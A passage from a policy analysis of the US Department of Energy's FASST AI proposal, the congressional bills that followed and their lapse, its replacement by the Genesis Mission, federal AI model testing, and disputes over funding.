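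DOE also depends on AI companies. The Senate bill would have required it to seek partnerships with private companies in every part of FASST. Argonne's researchers use OpenAI's models through an in-house gateway called Argo. Companies that voluntarily provide models for testing can stop if they dislike the findings. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the laboratories were probing companies' AI systems while building relationships with the private sector.

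The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to a newer federal scheme, in which the National Security Agency both sets the standard for AI models and decides which models meet it. The article recommends outside assessment by federally funded research centers, whose contracts limit their other work so that they don't depend on AI developers for money. Argonne is one of these centers, although the article's examples, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, all work for the Defense Department. Argonne and Livermore also used internal research funds for their part of the *EAIRA* work.

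Stevens could fairly have called DOE financially independent of AI companies, but "neutral" was an overstatement. DOE could have come closer to neutrality by separating its testers from its model builders and publishing the testers' criteria, but neither Stevens's slides nor the Senate bill provided for that. The bill put the risk program in the same centralized program that would build the models.

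### The 2025 AI Jam

The laboratories tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in February 2025 at a one-day event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports over 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, while Argonne's account reports 2,800 problems. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) reports that nearly 250 people from Los Alamos and Sandia took part.

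Anthropic's announcement, carried by AIwire as *Anthropic Partners with US National Labs for 1,000 Scientist AI Research Jam* (2025), described the event as an evaluation for scientific research and national-security applications. The instructions from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) suggest a more modest exercise. Participants had to choose questions that needed no confidential or sensitive information, which ruled out any serious test of weapons knowledge. They worked alone or in small teams on problems from their own fields, and had to share the models' outputs for evaluation and training. OpenAI ran two 45-minute webinars beforehand on how to structure questions.

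That is a sensible way to find out whether a product is useful to scientists, but it would be a poor safety test because one of the companies being tested had coached the testers.

### Who was testing models by late 2026

NNSA and the weapons laboratories did more of the work on dangerous abilities. In 2024, NNSA began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and Los Alamos agreed to study with OpenAI how models can help people with biological laboratory work. In August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the Biden order, Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Much of NNSA's testing is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge its scale.

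Argonne played a small part in this. Its main published contribution to testing for dangerous abilities is ChemRisk, which it developed with a weapons laboratory and described as a proof of concept.

The Commerce Department had the broadest access to company models. By mid-2026, its AI center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements didn't require the government to make its testing public. In July 2026, Commerce's standards institute, NIST, opened a platform that grades models on data kept exclusively for that purpose, according to Kelley's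 *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In October, the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the AI center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Argonne and Livermore had tried something similar with ChemRisk about 20 months earlier.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA the lead on cyberattacks. The agency's director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough for special handling. Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White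 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Senator Josh Hawley supported the June executive order but wanted testing to be mandatory. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill that would require DOE to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, as Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

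## Congress's response and the replacement of FASST by the Genesis Mission

DOE's plans for FASST far exceeded its funding request. The $455 million it requested was 53% more than it had spent on AI in fiscal 2023, AIP reported. The $32 billion a year that Stevens had in mind was only a goal in a bipartisan roadmap from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, which provided no money. Stevens pointed out that the 2023 executive order gave DOE a mandate to pursue FASST's objectives, but only with existing appropriations.

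Congress never gave FASST either of the two kinds of law that a new federal program usually needs: an authorization, which creates the program and may cap its spending, and an appropriation, which provides the money.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

Manchin and Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced their authorization bill on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap. The bill proposed $2.4 billion a year for five years. The annual amount was more than five times DOE's request for fiscal 2025, but the $12 billion total was at the low end of the tens of billions Kaushik had spoken of.

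Under the bill, national laboratories would have competed to run at least eight AI research centers. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, renewable for another five. Each was to choose a research goal it could reach within seven years. Eight centers at that minimum would have taken $240 million a year, a tenth of the total. The bill reserved another tenth for education and training, and required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the extra staff Stevens wanted. DOE could have divided the rest as it chose among computers, data, models and other uses.

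The centers closely resembled the hubs in Stevens's slides. The bill didn't guarantee one to Argonne or any other laboratory, but it required DOE to write a strategy consistent with the 2023 laboratory report and a 2024 laboratory report on AI for energy. So the laboratories would have competed for money under a strategy that their own leaders had largely drafted.

Under other sections of the bill, DOE would have built AI tools to speed up permits for energy projects, and federal regulators would have started work on a rule about using AI to process requests to connect power plants to the grid. The bill would also have given Fu's office a permanent basis in law.

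### The hearing of 12 September 2024

Manchin made his case at a hearing that also covered quantum computing and cybersecurity. He relied heavily on a chart showing that China produced 37% of high-quality research papers on AI and the United States 13%, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). He explained that the government doesn't trust China's reports of its spending, so papers had to serve as a proxy. But he then described the percentages as a measure of "capabilities", when they measured only each country's share of papers. Only months earlier, Stevens had told DOE's advisers that American companies led the world in commercial AI.

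Manchin's better argument was that nuclear security, genomics and advanced manufacturing include problems that don't yet have an established commercial market, and that DOE already had the people and machines to work on them.

He submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which all make or design computer hardware. Three of them had supplied the processors or built the machines for DOE's exascale program. The five companies knew the laboratories well and stood to gain from a program that would buy many computers. None of the companies developing the leading AI models signed the letter.

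Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, spent most of his opening statement on espionage. Citing a report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, he said that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and that some had gone on to help China develop military technology. He thought that most foreign researchers came in good faith but that Beijing could threaten their families or bribe them. He also complained that DOE had classified an outside review of its counterintelligence work and then refused to release it.

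Barrasso didn't object to the AI program itself. His concern still mattered for FASST because DOE's proposal to gather scattered scientific data and make it easy to train AI on would also make the data more useful to anyone who stole it.

### What the Senate committee changed

The committee reported a rewritten bill on 21 November 2024. The U.S. Senate printed both texts in one document, which makes them easy to compare:

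| | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the program | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
| AI centers | At least eight, at $30 million a year or more each | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
| Education and training | 10% of the money | No fixed share |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Foreign visitors | No provision | Counterintelligence review |

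The document gives no reason for removing the $2.4 billion. The change didn't take away any money, because appropriators would have had to provide it either way and could still have funded the program without a stated ceiling. But DOE would have been legally required to open eight centers and hire 500 people, with no figure to cite when asking appropriators to pay for them.

The new version authorized spending only for the review of foreign visitors, allowing "such sums as may be necessary". The review applied to visitors from countries that US intelligence agencies had named as direct threats to national security. According to the bill, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

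The measure was a fairly mild answer to Barrasso's complaint. DOE's counterintelligence office would have assessed the risks and advised the laboratories, but it couldn't have barred anyone. A laboratory could have ignored the advice, although DOE would have had to tell Congress every quarter how often that happened.

The committee also told DOE to consider spreading the centers across different regions, and to make sure, as far as practicable, that at least one worked on applied energy.

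The bill then went onto the Senate calendar, its last recorded step, with six weeks of that Congress left. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so it lapsed in January 2025. Manchin, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate at the same time.

### The House and the appropriators

Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the House version, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 18 September. It shared some of the Senate bill's language, including the call for "best-in-class" AI systems, but was more modest. It rewrote the law behind DOE's existing AI research program instead of creating a centralized one, required two research institutes instead of eight centers, and allowed DOE to hire researchers without specifying how many. It also required at least one testbed for making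 AI data centers more energy-efficient, while the Senate bill mainly called for reporting on the subject.

The House science committee approved the bill a week later by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*. The legislative tracker in AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) lists no further action.

FASST also did not get an appropriation of its own. Congress never passed a regular energy spending bill for fiscal 2025. Instead, in March 2025 it extended funding at roughly the previous year's level until the end of September. Such extensions leave little room for new programs.

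### Money for scientific models in the 2025 budget law

Congress funded something close to part of FASST in July 2025, in the Trump administration's budget reconciliation law. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Section 50404 of the law described a program and appropriated $150 million for it, available until 30 September 2026, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*. DOE could spend this money, unlike the billions authorized in the Senate bill, but it was only a sixteenth of what that bill had first authorized for a single year.

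The section directed DOE to work with industry to prepare the laboratories' scientific data for AI. It also directed DOE to begin "seed efforts" on self-improving models for science and engineering, and to offer the models to scientists through an "American science cloud", a system of government, university and private computing. "Self-improving" probably means that the models learn from new experimental results, perhaps from experiments they proposed themselves. The term is still striking in a law, because AI that improves itself is among the things safety researchers worry about most.

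The same law gave NNSA $115 million for AI. According to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, DOE chose to carry out its share through a public-private consortium and asked companies and universities how the consortium should work.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It put DOE in charge of building an AI platform that would use federal scientific data to train foundation models and create AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) pointed out that the order committed no funding.

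DOE announced its first $320 million in awards that December, using the reconciliation money and other appropriations. Zhang noted that DOE had first invited applications for some of these awards in 2024. Genesis therefore began partly by funding work that DOE had planned while still promoting FASST.

Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission. He told the House science committee that he would judge it by its computing capacity, the size of its datasets and their readiness for AI, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These measures cover the quality of the models, which Stevens's yearly targets did not, but Gil gave no numbers or deadlines.

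In March 2026 DOE offered $293 million for teams from laboratories, universities and companies to work on more than 20 national challenges. Smaller awards would be worth $500,000 to $750,000, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026). By October DOE had selected 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence for Science* (2026). Stevens had used a phrase close to "Super Intelligence for Science" in the Senate three years earlier.

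### Argonne's part in Genesis

Argonne received $30 million of the December 2025 awards for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is to build and deploy the self-improving models. This gave the laboratory a formal role in developing scientific models across many fields, which it never had in FASST. The sum is small compared with the funding in the original Senate bill, which would have guaranteed every center that much each year. Another $40 million went to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which will host the models and data.

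Argonne is also due to get much larger computers. In October 2025 DOE and Nvidia announced Equinox, which will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, which will have 100,000 and also involves the cloud company Oracle. They said the two would together reach 2,200 AI exaflops, more than twice what Stevens had wanted by 2030.

That figure works out at 20,000 trillion operations a second per GPU, over 40 times the peak for Aurora's GPUs. The new chips are faster, but much of the difference comes from counting less precise arithmetic and assuming that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. Counted in the same way as Aurora's 29 exaflops, the two machines' combined peak would be around 250 exaflops. This would still exceed Stevens's target for 2028 and greatly reduce the shortage of computing that he had warned about.

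### How Genesis differs from FASST

Genesis has kept FASST's emphasis on data. Gil called data "the heart of the equation" and promised to make scientific datasets usable, field by field. In November 2026 he said this still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Stevens had expected data preparation to be the slow part, and so far he seems to have been right.

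Companies have a bigger role in Genesis than Stevens gave them in FASST. FASST was also meant to involve companies, but Stevens presented government-built models as the main product. Genesis scientists can start with commercial models, which is closer to what Lockwood recommended. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (probably meaning prepaid use of commercial models) and other help. A consortium for outside partners grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

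DOE is still pursuing public models. In August 2026 it invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to news items in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). But most of the work looks much more dispersed than Stevens's plan for about a dozen large models. If the $293 million paid for all 297 projects, the average award would be just under $1 million. Argonne's consortium and the shared platform are closer than these hundreds of small projects to the large, focused campaigns requested in the 2023 laboratory report.

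The dispersed approach is defensible because commercial models have improved so much since 2023 that a small team can now do useful work without first training a large model, and because DOE can expand the projects that succeed. But this approach makes shared data and computing more important, since a team with $750,000 can't build its own.

Safety has become much less prominent. FASST's roadmap and the Senate bill both included safety research, but none of Gil's four measures of success concerns safety. The summary in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, doesn't mention safety testing of the self-improving models the section funds. Individual Genesis projects may well study reliability, since scientists need models they can trust. But Genesis also makes DOE more dependent on AI companies, which further weakens DOE's claim to be a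 neutral tester.

### The dispute over money

Scientists worried from the start that Genesis would take money from other research. Four days before the order, DOE announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in a two-paragraph press release. Cho, a science journalist, reported fears that DOE would carve the new office out of its $8.2 billion Office of Science. At Gil's hearing that December, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, supported Genesis but said the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science, canceled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists".

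The fiscal 2027 budget request made the trade-off clearer. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office while proposing to cut the Office of Science by 13%, according to AIP. The administration also wanted to close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects observations of clouds and sunlight for climate research. That is an odd choice for a program built around scientific data, because it would leave less data for training models.

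Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that spending $300 million on the Genesis challenges was "a good thing to do". But he was concerned that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation, which had funded decades of research behind today's AI, by 55%.

By November 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which he disputed in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. But most of the mission's money comes from regular DOE appropriations that the Office of Science used to spend, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "diverting". Physicists who win Genesis awards are still doing physics with DOE money, but there is less funding available for projects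 that don't involve AI. Unless Congress adds money, Genesis can grow only by drawing on other parts of DOE's budget or getting outside help.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, but they can commit only what Congress gives them. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting what Genesis could achieve, and that he had "no bigger priority" than Congress.

House appropriators backed the Genesis Mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026). Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft bill, published in November 2026, recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis across three DOE offices. That is only slightly more than the $455 million DOE requested for AI in fiscal 2025, though the two budgets don't cover exactly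 the same work. Congress has not yet agreed on a final bill, and DOE is operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.
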